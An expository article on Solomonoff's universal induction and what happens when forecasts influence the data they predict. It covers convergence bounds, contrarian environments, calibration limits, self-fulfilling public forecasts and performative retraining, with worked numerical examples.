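# Universal induction when a predictor's outputs influence what it predicts

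## Universal induction and its assumption that forecasts leave the data alone

Universal induction is a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff put forward in 1964. It describes an ideal predictor that receives data one symbol at a time and, before each symbol arrives, assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. The predictor considers every explanation of the data that a computer program can express, gives more weight to shorter programs, and drops those that the data contradict. If the data come from any computable process, random or not, the predictor's probabilities converge on the true ones, and the expected sum of its squared errors over all time is finite.

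The guarantee assumes that the process influences the predictor but not the reverse. Many real forecasts violate this assumption. A published warning that a bank may fail can cause the run that makes it fail, and a forecast of heavy traffic on a road can lead drivers to avoid that road. When forecasts affect the data, the usual proof of convergence fails at a step that depends on how the predictor works. In some cases, no forecast would still be correct after it was announced.

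### The Solomonoff predictor

The data are bits, and x denotes the bits seen so far. The hypotheses are programs for a fixed universal computer U, a machine that can run any program. Each program prints a finite or infinite string of bits. A program p of length |p| bits has prior weight 2^(−|p|), so each additional bit halves the weight.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive these weights from a principle of indifference. Treat all programs of some large length ℓ alike. A program that needs only |p| bits then turns up 2^(ℓ−|p|) times among them, once for each way of padding it out with bits that make no difference, and its share of the total comes to 2^(−|p|). The same number is the chance that a series of fair coin flips would spell out the program. The Solomonoff predictor, M, adds up these weights:

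M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program once, without its padding, so M(x) is the probability that U, fed coin flips, prints something that starts with x. The rule for conditional probability then gives the forecast probability that the next bit is 1 as M(1|x) = M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the procedure as rounds of elimination. Each observation rules out every program that printed a different bit or stopped printing. The forecast for 1 is the share of the surviving weight on programs whose next bit is 1. Suppose U had only three programs. A 3-bit program prints 1 forever and has weight 1/8, a 4-bit program repeats 01 and has weight 1/16, and a 5-bit program repeats 110 and has weight 1/32. The observations 1, 1 rule out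 the 4-bit program, which leaves a total weight of 5/32. The 3-bit program, whose next bit is 1, has 4/32 of that, so the forecast for another 1 is 80 percent. If a 0 comes instead, only the 5-bit program is left.

The programs are deterministic, but M also covers random processes such as a biased coin. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted sum over probabilistic processes ν. Each ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν's probabilities. The processes with positive weight make up the predictor's hypothesis class.

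### Dominance and the convergence bound

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. So for every process μ in the class and every string x, leaving the constant factor aside,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

This property is called dominance. M assigns any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ assigns, and the fraction does not shrink as the data grow.

Its use is easiest to see for a source without randomness. Hutter gives the argument in passing in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. If a predictor always guesses the bit that M makes more probable, it is wrong only when M gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half. Each wrong guess therefore reduces M's probability for the whole string by half or more. That probability cannot fall below 2^(−K(μ)), because μ gives the actual string probability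 1, so the predictor makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses in an infinite sequence.

For a random source the argument runs through logarithms. By dominance, ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is never more than K(μ)·ln 2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so this logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each bit. The expected value of each term, if μ really generates the data, is the relative entropy between the true probabilities for that bit and M's forecast, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie. Pinsker's inequality puts the relative entropy for a bit at no less than twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1. Adding up over all bits gives

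total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

Hutter's own theorem adds the errors on both symbols, which doubles the constant for bits. In *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2000) gives the halved form, credits it to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff, and notes that it holds up to an additive constant. The additive constant comes from the factor left aside above.

If a source's shortest description is 100 bits long, the total expected squared error is at most about 34.7, however long the sequence runs. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,466. The bound doesn't determine when they occur. For example, Rathmanner and Hutter note that after n ones in a row, M's probability for a 0 is about 2^(−K(n)), so it jumps up again whenever n has a short description, as one million does.

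The figure of 100 bits depends on the choice of U, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers this a serious weakness, because for any given sequence the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg also argues that the proof of convergence doesn't use the preference for short programs. It relies only on dominance, which any positive weights on the same class would provide, with different constants.

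### Why M is uncomputable and only a semimeasure

A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) each time a program p finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x), but no one can tell at any stage how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing new for a long time may still print more. A forecast is a quotient of two such totals, so its approximations can rise or fall as they converge.

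No program can compute M's forecasts exactly, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Suppose that a program could. Another program could then run that calculation and print, at every step, a bit to which M gives a probability of at most one half. This second program would be one of M's own hypotheses, with some positive weight w, so by dominance M would give its output a probability of at least w at every length. But M would also give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t), which falls below w once t is large enough, so the first program cannot exist. An environment that contradicts each forecast thus first appears in the theory as a device in a proof. Sterkenburg traces the reasoning to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The same reasoning shows that for every computable predictor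 there is a computable sequence that it never learns.

M is also not strictly a probability distribution. Some programs print x and then compute forever without printing another bit. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). An assignment that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. Restricting the hypotheses to true probability distributions would avoid this loss, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) points out that no algorithm can list all the computable ones. Algorithms can list the larger class of semimeasures that computers can approximate from below, and M itself belongs to that class.

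*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to read the missing probability, either as a real chance that the sequence ends or as a defect of the predictor, which doesn't specify how the missing part divides among the possible continuations. For forecasting, a simple fix is to rescale the two next-bit probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1. The rescaled predictor keeps dominance, and Solomonoff notes in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that its error bound is tighter than the original M's.

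### The two assumptions

One assumption of the convergence proof is that the true source μ has positive prior weight. This condition is called a grain of truth, a term from the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers the version for repeated games, in which each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. Hutter considers the condition mild for universal prediction, arguing that every valid physical theory is computable to any desired precision. Sterkenburg considers it a real restriction, since it amounts to a hard-to-assess claim about what nature can produce.

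The proof also assumes that the source does not depend on the forecasts. In Hutter's set-up, a decision based on a forecast can change the predictor's loss but never the next symbol, just as taking an umbrella keeps a person dry but does not change the weather. "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it," Hutter writes. Soares makes the same point about the structure of the problem. The predictor and its environment are separate processes linked only by an observation channel, whereas any real predictor is part of the world it predicts.

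The two assumptions are closely connected. M's forecast is a function of the past bits, so a source that responds to the forecast still gives the next bit a definite probability based on those bits. The theorem would cover that source if it had positive weight. But computing the source's probabilities generally requires M's forecasts, which no program can compute, so feedback tends to remove the grain of truth.

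Weaker predictors have the same problem. Soares imagines one that considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps between observations. The predictor needs more than t steps to check all these programs, so any world that contains it is too slow to be among its hypotheses, and it assigns probability zero to its own existence. Greater computing power, at least in its ordinary form, does not help either. Kusum notes that if the predictor and its hypotheses both gain access to a deterministic oracle, a device that answers questions no program can, the hypotheses again cannot compute the best predictor's forecasts.

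### When the forecast feeds back

Suppose a predictor announces a probability p for some event, and people hear it in time to respond. The event then has probability f(p), where f is the reaction function. If nobody responds, f is constant and the classical theory applies. A forecast with f(p) = p is a fixed point, or self-consistent forecast, and is still correct after it is announced.

A traffic service might announce every morning the probability that a certain bridge will jam that evening. If it announces 0 percent, drivers keep to their habits and a jam has probability 0.8. Higher forecasts lead more drivers to take another route, so that after a forecast of p the probability of a jam is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 80 percent would be correct if drivers kept to their habits, but announcing it lowers the probability to 32 percent. A forecast of 50 percent is right, since 0.8 − 0.3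 = 0.5. If the service started at 80 percent and each day announced the true probability of the day before, its forecasts would be 80, 32, 61, 44 and 54 percent over the first five days and would approach 50 percent.

The true probability at each step is now f(p), where p is the forecast. Convergence therefore means that the distance between p and f(p) goes to zero, which can happen only if the forecasts approach a fixed point of f.

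One guarantee still holds with feedback, because it requires no assumption about the source. Sterkenburg derives from dominance that on every sequence, M's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most a constant. The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With feedback, this guarantee is less useful than it seems, because it compares M with the rival hypothesis on the sequence that M's announcements helped to produce, and the rival's own announcements might have produced a different one.

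Feedback also disturbs the usual way of rewarding accuracy. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the highest expected reward for reporting their true probability, provided that the report does not affect the event. Squared error, used as a penalty, is one such rule. If an event has probability q regardless of the report, the expected penalty for reporting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the best report is p = q. When q is f(p), the second term also varies with the report, and the proof that honesty is best fails. This matters for universal induction because Soares poses Solomonoff's problem as achieving the best average logarithmic score, another proper rule, across environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily.

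Feedback can mean two different things. In the bridge example, drivers respond to the announced forecast, so it becomes one of the causes of the next observation, even though the data may contain only a daily record of jams. In other cases, the predictor's input includes its own outputs. For example, the service might log its announcements alongside the traffic counts and use the predictor to continue the whole log. This can happen even if no driver ever sees an announcement.

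The standard theory of agents avoids the second situation through how it treats actions. AIXI, Hutter's extension of universal induction to an agent that acts for reward, uses hypotheses that give probabilities for observations once the actions are supplied. Leike and Hutter stress that such a hypothesis is not a joint distribution over actions and observations. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call this the decoupled view and instead propose an embedded agent, which predicts its own actions along with everything else. This links the agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its surroundings, so its own action can be evidence about the environment, for instance about what a similar agent will do.

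When a forecast can affect the outcome, there may be no forecast that would come true if announced, or there may be several, in which case accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to announce. When the predictor's input includes its own outputs, it may treat its own forecasts as evidence about the world and update its beliefs accordingly.

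## Worlds that read the forecast and contradict it

For every computable forecasting rule, there is a program that contradicts each of its forecasts, like the one in the proof that M is uncomputable. This program, called a contrarian environment, outputs 1 if the rule's probability for a 1 is below one half and 0 otherwise. Its reaction function is f(p) = 1 for p < 1/2 and f(p) = 0 for p ≥ 1/2, so it has no fixed point, and every forecast p differs from f(p) by at least one half.

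Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After n bits, k of them ones, it forecasts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Its first forecast is 1/2, so the environment outputs 0. The forecast drops to 1/3, the environment outputs 1, and the forecast returns to 1/2. The bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. A person would soon notice the pattern, but Laplace's rule only counts ones, and it never gives the bit that comes next a probability above 1/2. A predictor that recognizes alternation would do well on this sequence, but it would still fail in the contrarian environment built from its own forecasts.

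### Putnam's argument and its extensions

Putnam used this kind of argument against Carnap's attempt to define a degree of confirmation, a number for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He treated such a definition as the design of a learning machine and set two conditions for it. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the machine's probability for the next instance of the pattern should eventually rise above one half and stay there. Second, one should be able to compute how many more instances would raise it above one half.

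No machine can meet both conditions. A program can print ones until the machine's probability for another 1 exceeds one half, then print a 0, and repeat this forever. The second condition lets the program compute how long each run of ones must be, so the sequence is computable. But the machine's probability for the correct bit falls below one half again and again, which violates the first condition.

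In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg describes Carnap's reply to Putnam. One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that red objects occupy the prime-numbered positions in a series. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and he limited his own theory to laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Universal induction can't use this reply, because it aims to learn every computable pattern.

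Putnam thought that science escapes the problem by using another method. It keeps a list of the hypotheses proposed so far, accepts the first one that fits the data, and replaces it when it fails. This method finds any true computable hypothesis that someone eventually proposes. But no program can list all and only the computable hypotheses, so the proposals would have to come from a source that no computer can match. Sterkenburg argues, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, that a Bayesian predictor with the same outside help would do equally well.

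In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg extends the argument to predictors that computers can only approximate. Suppose a computer could approximate M's forecasts from below, with estimates that never fall or exceed the true value, as it can M's probabilities for whole strings. A program could then print 1s until its estimate of the forecast for another 1 passed one half. This would eventually happen because M learns the sequence of all ones, and the true forecast would then be above one half too. The program would then print a 0 and start again. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M's forecasts would never converge on it, which contradicts the convergence theorem. So any method of approximating M's forecasts must sometimes lower its estimates. For predictors of this weaker kind, Putnam's construction works again once the environment has an oracle for the halting problem, and Sterkenburg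 notes that the same happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard ranking of uncomputable problems.

A related limit applies to predictors that give probabilities to sentences instead of bits. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) consider a language that contains arithmetic and terms for observations. No formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, because the formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues weaken the requirement by basing probabilities on what is provable. Arithmetic can define some of the resulting functions, but computers still cannot compute them.

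### M in its own contrarian environment

Now suppose the environment outputs 1 if M(1|x) is below one half and 0 otherwise. Since M(0|x) and M(1|x) add up to less than 1, M(0|x) is below one half whenever M(1|x) is at least one half. M therefore always assigns the next bit a probability below one half, so its base-2 logarithmic loss is more than 1 bit at every step. The rescaled version of M loses at least 1 bit per step in an environment that applies the same rule to the rescaled forecasts.

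A short program with access to M's forecasts could predict the environment without loss by repeating its calculation. Suppose the program is 200 bits long. If it were one of M's hypotheses, dominance would limit M's total loss to 200 bits, but M has lost more than that after 200 steps. The program is therefore not one of M's hypotheses. Because the environment depends on M's forecasts, M's hypotheses lack the grain of truth that the convergence theorem requires, so M's losses don't contradict the theorem.

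An ordinary program, which has no access to M, can't compress the sequence any more than it could compress a series of coin flips. M gives the first 1,000 bits a probability below 2^(−1000), and a program that printed them would contribute its own weight to that probability, so it must be more than 1,000 bits long.

By dominance, M's total loss can exceed that of each of its hypotheses by at most a constant. One of these hypotheses is a fair coin, which loses exactly 1 bit per step. M loses more than 1 bit at every step, so the excesses must add up to a finite total. This requires M's forecasts to approach one half, even though anyone who knew its exact forecast could name the next bit with certainty.

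Anyone who uses M in practice has to stop approximating it at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and therefore no longer universal. Its contrarian environment is then an ordinary program, which M would learn but the approximation would not.

An environment can also receive M's forecasts without computing them. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box, which anyone could build, that flashes a red light when it receives the prediction "green" and a green light when it receives "red". In a version that the philosopher Michael Scriven discussed in 1965, the device instead simulates the predictor, so it matters which of them calculates faster. Ismael argues that speed is irrelevant if the predictor has to reveal its prediction first. No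 amount of information or computing power helps, because the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does. A second forecaster who heard the announcement and kept quiet could predict the box perfectly.

### When only part of the data depends on the forecasts

A world that responds to forecasts may still contain regularities that do not depend on the forecasts. Suppose that every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything, as in 00 11 11 00. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether M always learns the copying rule. They were motivated by classification, in which a program learns to label images. The rule for the labels may be simple even if no simple process generates the images.

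M can provably fail when the odd bits are chosen using M's own probabilities. Given a number n, the construction builds a string z bit by bit while approximating M from below. Whenever the approximate probability of z followed by some bit exceeds 2^(−n), it adds the opposite bit to z. Each addition removes more than 2^(−n) from the remaining probability, so the string stops growing after fewer than 2^n additions. The two possible continuations of z then have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−n).

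The string z is much more probable than its continuations, because a program that contains n can carry out the construction and print z. M(z) is therefore at least about 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for n. If n is 20 and we ignore constant factors, M(z) is at least about 2^(−8.6), while the continuations together have at most 2^(−19), or less than 0.1 percent of M(z). Nearly all of M(z) then comes from programs that print z and nothing more. These include the program that carries out the construction, which prints z and then waits forever for an approximation to cross the threshold.

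Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together for larger and larger n and then write every bit twice. The resulting sequence obeys the copying rule, but at infinitely many even positions M's probability for the copied bit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount. M still gives the right bit a higher probability than the wrong one, but it errs by assigning a substantial probability to the sequence stopping.

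Normalization rescales the two next-bit probabilities so that they add up to 1, which removes the probability reserved for stopping. If M gave the right bit 0.300, the wrong bit 0.001 and stopping 0.699, the normalized forecast for the right bit would be 0.300/0.301, or 99.7 percent. Lattimore and colleagues prove that normalized M learns the copying rule on every sequence that obeys it, no matter how the odd bits are generated. They prove the same for every other rule that a program can apply to all possible pasts.

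The proof considers programs whose output breaks the rule. A computer can detect the first wrong bit, so each such program can be treated as halting there. Programs that print a given string and then halt carry a vanishing share of the total weight of programs that print it, so the probability of the wrong bit becomes negligible compared with that of the right bit.

Normalization makes little difference for ordinary data. If the source is a true probability distribution in M's class, M's forecasts converge on probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves little for normalization to correct. Here the odd-numbered bits come from outside the class, and they repeatedly produce strings after which most of M's remaining weight is on programs that have stopped.

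The guarantee for normalized M is also much weaker than Solomonoff's bound. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that the sum of the errors on copied bits can grow without limit, although slowly. The squared errors have a finite sum, but for a rule with a k-bit program, the bound on that sum grows like k^4 · 2^(2k), whereas Solomonoff's bound for a complete source grows in proportion to k. Whether a bound polynomial in k holds for all such rules is an open question. If the predictor takes the odd bits as given and assigns them no probabilities, the errors on the copied bits have a finite sum.

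The original proof of the 2011 result for normalized M relied on a theorem known only from a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give an independent proof for a slightly narrower class of rules. They think that ordinary M fails for some choices of universal semimeasure but not for all.

They illustrate the slow convergence with the sunrise. Suppose the even bits record whether the sun rises, which it always does, and the odd bits come from a black box with no known connection to the sun. The predicted probability that the sun fails to rise the next day goes to zero. But for some outputs of the box, it falls so slowly that the predicted probability of the sun rising on every later day, calculated with the box's outputs as they arrive, is zero. No program can generate such outputs, and every computable probability distribution gives them probability zero, so they would not arise by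 ordinary chance.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter apply the 2011 theorems to agents, with actions in place of the odd bits. Kusum proves a version for predictors with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

### Calibration and the order of moves

Calibration is a weaker goal than predicting every bit. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian forecaster, whose probabilities all come from conditioning a single prior on the data, assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. He left open whether some prior is calibrated on every possible sequence.

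In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists. The proof uses a reaction function without a fixed point. After a forecast of p, it rains with probability p + 1/2 if p is at most 1/2, and with probability 1 − p otherwise. It then rains on about 80 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, and on about 20 percent of those with a forecast of 80 percent. For any forecast that is repeated often, the frequency of rain on those days approaches a different number.

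A stronger conclusion, for which Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* cites Oakes and Dawid's comment on Oakes's article, is that no deterministic forecaster passes even a crude test on every sequence. The test divides days by whether the forecast was at least one half, then compares the average forecast in each group with the frequency of the event. The contrarian environment makes every such forecaster fail. With Laplace's rule, for example, the forecast is exactly 50 percent on every second day, and the event never happens on those days. On the other days the forecast is lower and the event always happens.

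An environment can ruin a forecaster's calibration without contradicting every forecast. Belot imagines two players who take turns adding stretches of data. One may add anything, and the other contradicts the forecasts until the average error in one group exceeds a quarter. Both players take infinitely many turns, so errors this large keep recurring. Belot concludes that calibration fails on "typical" sequences, in a topological sense. Dawid had pointed out that every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns total probability zero to the set of sequences on which no computable forecaster is calibrated. Neither result determines how likely a forecaster is to meet a sequence on which calibration fails. For a published forecast, that depends on whether people who hear it have reasons to act against it.

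Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, avoid the impossibility by letting the forecaster choose each forecast at random. If a coin flip decides between 49 and 51 percent, and the weather is settled before the flip, then rain cannot be confined to the 49 percent days. Sergiu Hart found a short proof that this works in general. With a fixed number of days and a finite list of permitted forecasts, a forecaster who knew the world's probability of rain each morning could announce the nearest permitted number and be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if a player can guarantee a result against any random strategy the opponent reveals in advance, then the player has a single random strategy that guarantees it against all of them. So some random forecasting rule is nearly calibrated whatever the world does.

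*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes this setting as one where the world's response can depend on everything about the forecaster except the outcome of the random choice. Gupta and Ramdas prove that the best error rate achievable in general in this setting shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T days. Belot notes that randomizing makes no difference if the world responds to the forecast that was actually drawn. A traffic service gains nothing by picking a forecast at random and then broadcasting it, because drivers respond to the number they hear. Randomizing helps only when the world responds to the service's past forecasts or to its general policy.

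Sham Kakade and Dean Foster kept the forecasts deterministic and made the calibration test less strict. The world can then know each forecast before it acts. Ordinary calibration treats forecasts of 49.9 and 50.1 percent as unrelated, or as falling on opposite sides of a sharp boundary. Their test averages the errors with weights that change continuously with the forecast, so nearly equal forecasts get nearly equal weights.

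One way to pass such a test is to calculate, for each possible forecast p, a total of past errors (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast), giving more weight to days when the forecast was close to p. This total varies continuously with p. If it is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p. If it is positive everywhere, past forecasts were too low, and the forecaster announces 1, so the next error cannot be positive. If it is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0. Whatever the outcome, the next error cannot have the same sign as the total at the announced forecast, and the weighted averages of the errors go to zero.

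If readers privately round the announced number up or down at random, and the outcome does not depend on how they rounded, the rounded forecasts can also be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

M passes the continuous test in its own contrarian environment. Its forecasts and the frequency of ones both approach one half, because otherwise some biased coin among its hypotheses would predict the sequence better than M by more than dominance allows. But M fails the test that separates forecasts below one half from the rest. At the odds implied by M's forecasts, a bettor would win every bet by betting on 1 when the forecast is below one half and on 0 otherwise.

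## Forecasts that come true because they are announced

A world that reacts to forecasts may make them come true or contradict them. Several different forecasts of the same event may each come true if announced. Economists and sociologists were arguing about both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts before Solomonoff published his theory.

### The dispute over public forecasts

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible using economic theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain his reasoning that a forecast published with authority changes what people do, and therefore the outcome. If the forecaster corrects for this reaction and publishes a new number, people react to that too, and the corrections never end. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing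 from Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier, but if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should ride to Dover.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described a fictional solvent bank that fails because enough depositors believe a false rumor that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true, and he called a forecast that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy". Neither happens in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists later names for Merton's idea, including "bootstrapped induction" (1983).

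Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when a forecast can still be right after publication. They distinguished private forecasts, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which can lead some voters to join the expected winner and others to support the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. As Palacio-Vera (2023) recounts in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Grunberg and Modigliani inferred that the main difficulty in predicting social events was the ordinary one of getting the private forecast right.

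### Why a continuous reaction function has a fixed point

For a single probability, a drawing is enough to prove the result. The graph of the reaction function f lies in a square, with the forecast p on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability f(p) on the vertical axis. The fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the graph cannot be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. A graph without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. When a forecast consists of several numbers, such as the probabilities of five election results, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that every continuous function from the set of such forecasts to itself leaves at least one forecast unchanged.

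A correct forecast can exist even if Morgenstern's series of corrections never reaches it. Suppose f(p) = 1 − p. If a forecaster starts at 80 percent and always moves to the number that would have been right the last time, the forecasts alternate between 20 and 80 percent forever. A forecast of 50 percent would have been right immediately. Grunberg and Modigliani defended this point in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken their theorem to mean that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public after a series of failures.

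However, the forecaster has to know f to calculate the fixed point. Palacio-Vera considers this demanding, because f depends on how much people believe the forecast. In the bridge example, f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p and the correct forecast is 50 percent. If only half as many drivers respond, the function becomes 0.8 − 0.3p. If the traffic service doesn't know this and announces 50 percent, jams will occur on 65 percent of evenings. The correct forecast would be about 62 percent.

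Critics have also questioned whether the mathematics applies to society. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem is misplaced and that the proof mainly depends on assumptions about society. Another objection is that votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share can't vary continuously. This matters little in a large electorate. If f stays within a small distance of some continuous function, that function's fixed point is a forecast that misses by at most that distance. With 1,000 voters, rounding to the nearest voter changes a vote share by at most 0.05 percentage points.

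Larger jumps are a more serious problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that school counselors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability is below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can change a student's prospects abruptly. Perdomo gives a simple function with a jump:

f(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5

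This function has no fixed point, since the event is always one percentage point more or less likely than the forecast. A contrarian environment also has a jump at one half, but every forecast there is off by at least 50 points. So the lack of a fixed point doesn't show how wrong the best available forecast must be.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in standard models of markets under uncertainty, even when the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

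### One fixed point or several

If the slope of f is below 1 everywhere, f(p) − p falls as p rises, so f has at most one fixed point. This includes every reaction function that slopes downward, like the one for the bridge. Palacio-Vera relates the direction of the slope to people's motives. A forecast of heavy traffic reduces traffic because drivers want to do the opposite of what most others do. Depositors want to do the same as the others, so a forecast of a bank run makes a run more likely. Only when people want to do the same as others can f rise steeply enough to have several fixed points.

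Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three. A newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product on the right is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would be correct once announced.

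The slope at each fixed point determines whether small errors shrink or grow. At 0.1 the slope is 0.4, so a forecast that is one percentage point too high makes the true probability only about 0.4 points higher than 10 percent. Correcting the forecast to that probability brings it closer to the fixed point. Errors also shrink at 0.9, where the slope is 0.64, so both fixed points are stable. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so errors grow and the fixed point is unstable.

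Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, and each year it announces as its forecast the share of them that suffered a run the year before. The table shows these forecasts in percent for two starting points.

| Year | Starting at 50 | Starting at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 44.6 | 73.8 |
| 4 | 36.7 | 78.1 |
| 6 | 26.3 | 82.4 |
| 8 | 16.6 | 85.8 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 88.0 |

Both columns have the same banks, depositors and reaction function. Runs become rare if the first forecast is below 60 percent and common if it is above. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) treats this as the main difficulty with asking for a self-consistent forecast: such forecasts usually exist, but there are often several, and picking one affects the world.

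### Retraining on data that the forecasts produced

Many machine learning systems go through a similar process, because their developers retrain them on recent data. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues analyzed this practice in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In each round, the developers deploy the model that best fits the data produced under the previous model. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

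For a single probability scored by squared error, the best fit is the observed frequency. With enough data, this frequency is close to f(p), so retraining replaces p with f(p), as in the bank example. The stable forecasts are therefore exactly the fixed points of f.

The main theorem gives conditions under which retraining converges to a single stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state it with three numbers:

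- γ measures how sharply the average loss curves upward as the model's parameters move away from their best values.
- β measures how strongly a change in a data point can change the slope of the loss.
- ε, the sensitivity, measures how far the distribution of the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. The proof shows that the same bound holds for the distance between any two models when both are retrained. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that repeated retraining converges to the stable model from every starting point.

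For a single probability with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the steepest slope of f in either direction, so the condition requires ε to be less than 1. The bridge example has a slope of −0.6 and meets the condition, so each round multiplies the size of the error by 0.6. The bank example has a maximum slope of about 1.245 and fails it. Retraining still converges there, but where it ends up depends on the starting point. With f(p) = 1 − p, the slope is exactly −1 and retraining can alternate forever, even though there is only one fixed point.

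*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining reaches the stable model only in the infinite limit, so in practice developers stop once the updates fall below some threshold. But updates can also be small near an unstable fixed point of f. If the newspaper announced 59 percent, the next forecast would be about 58.8 percent. Developers who stopped once changes fell below half a point would conclude that the forecast had settled, although further retraining would take it down to 10 percent.

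### Self-consistent forecasts for an unknown reaction function

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently find nearly self-consistent forecasts without knowing the reaction function f, even if f has jumps. The method can build on the kind of rule that passes the continuous calibration test. Such a rule works even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also works when outcomes follow a fixed but unknown f.

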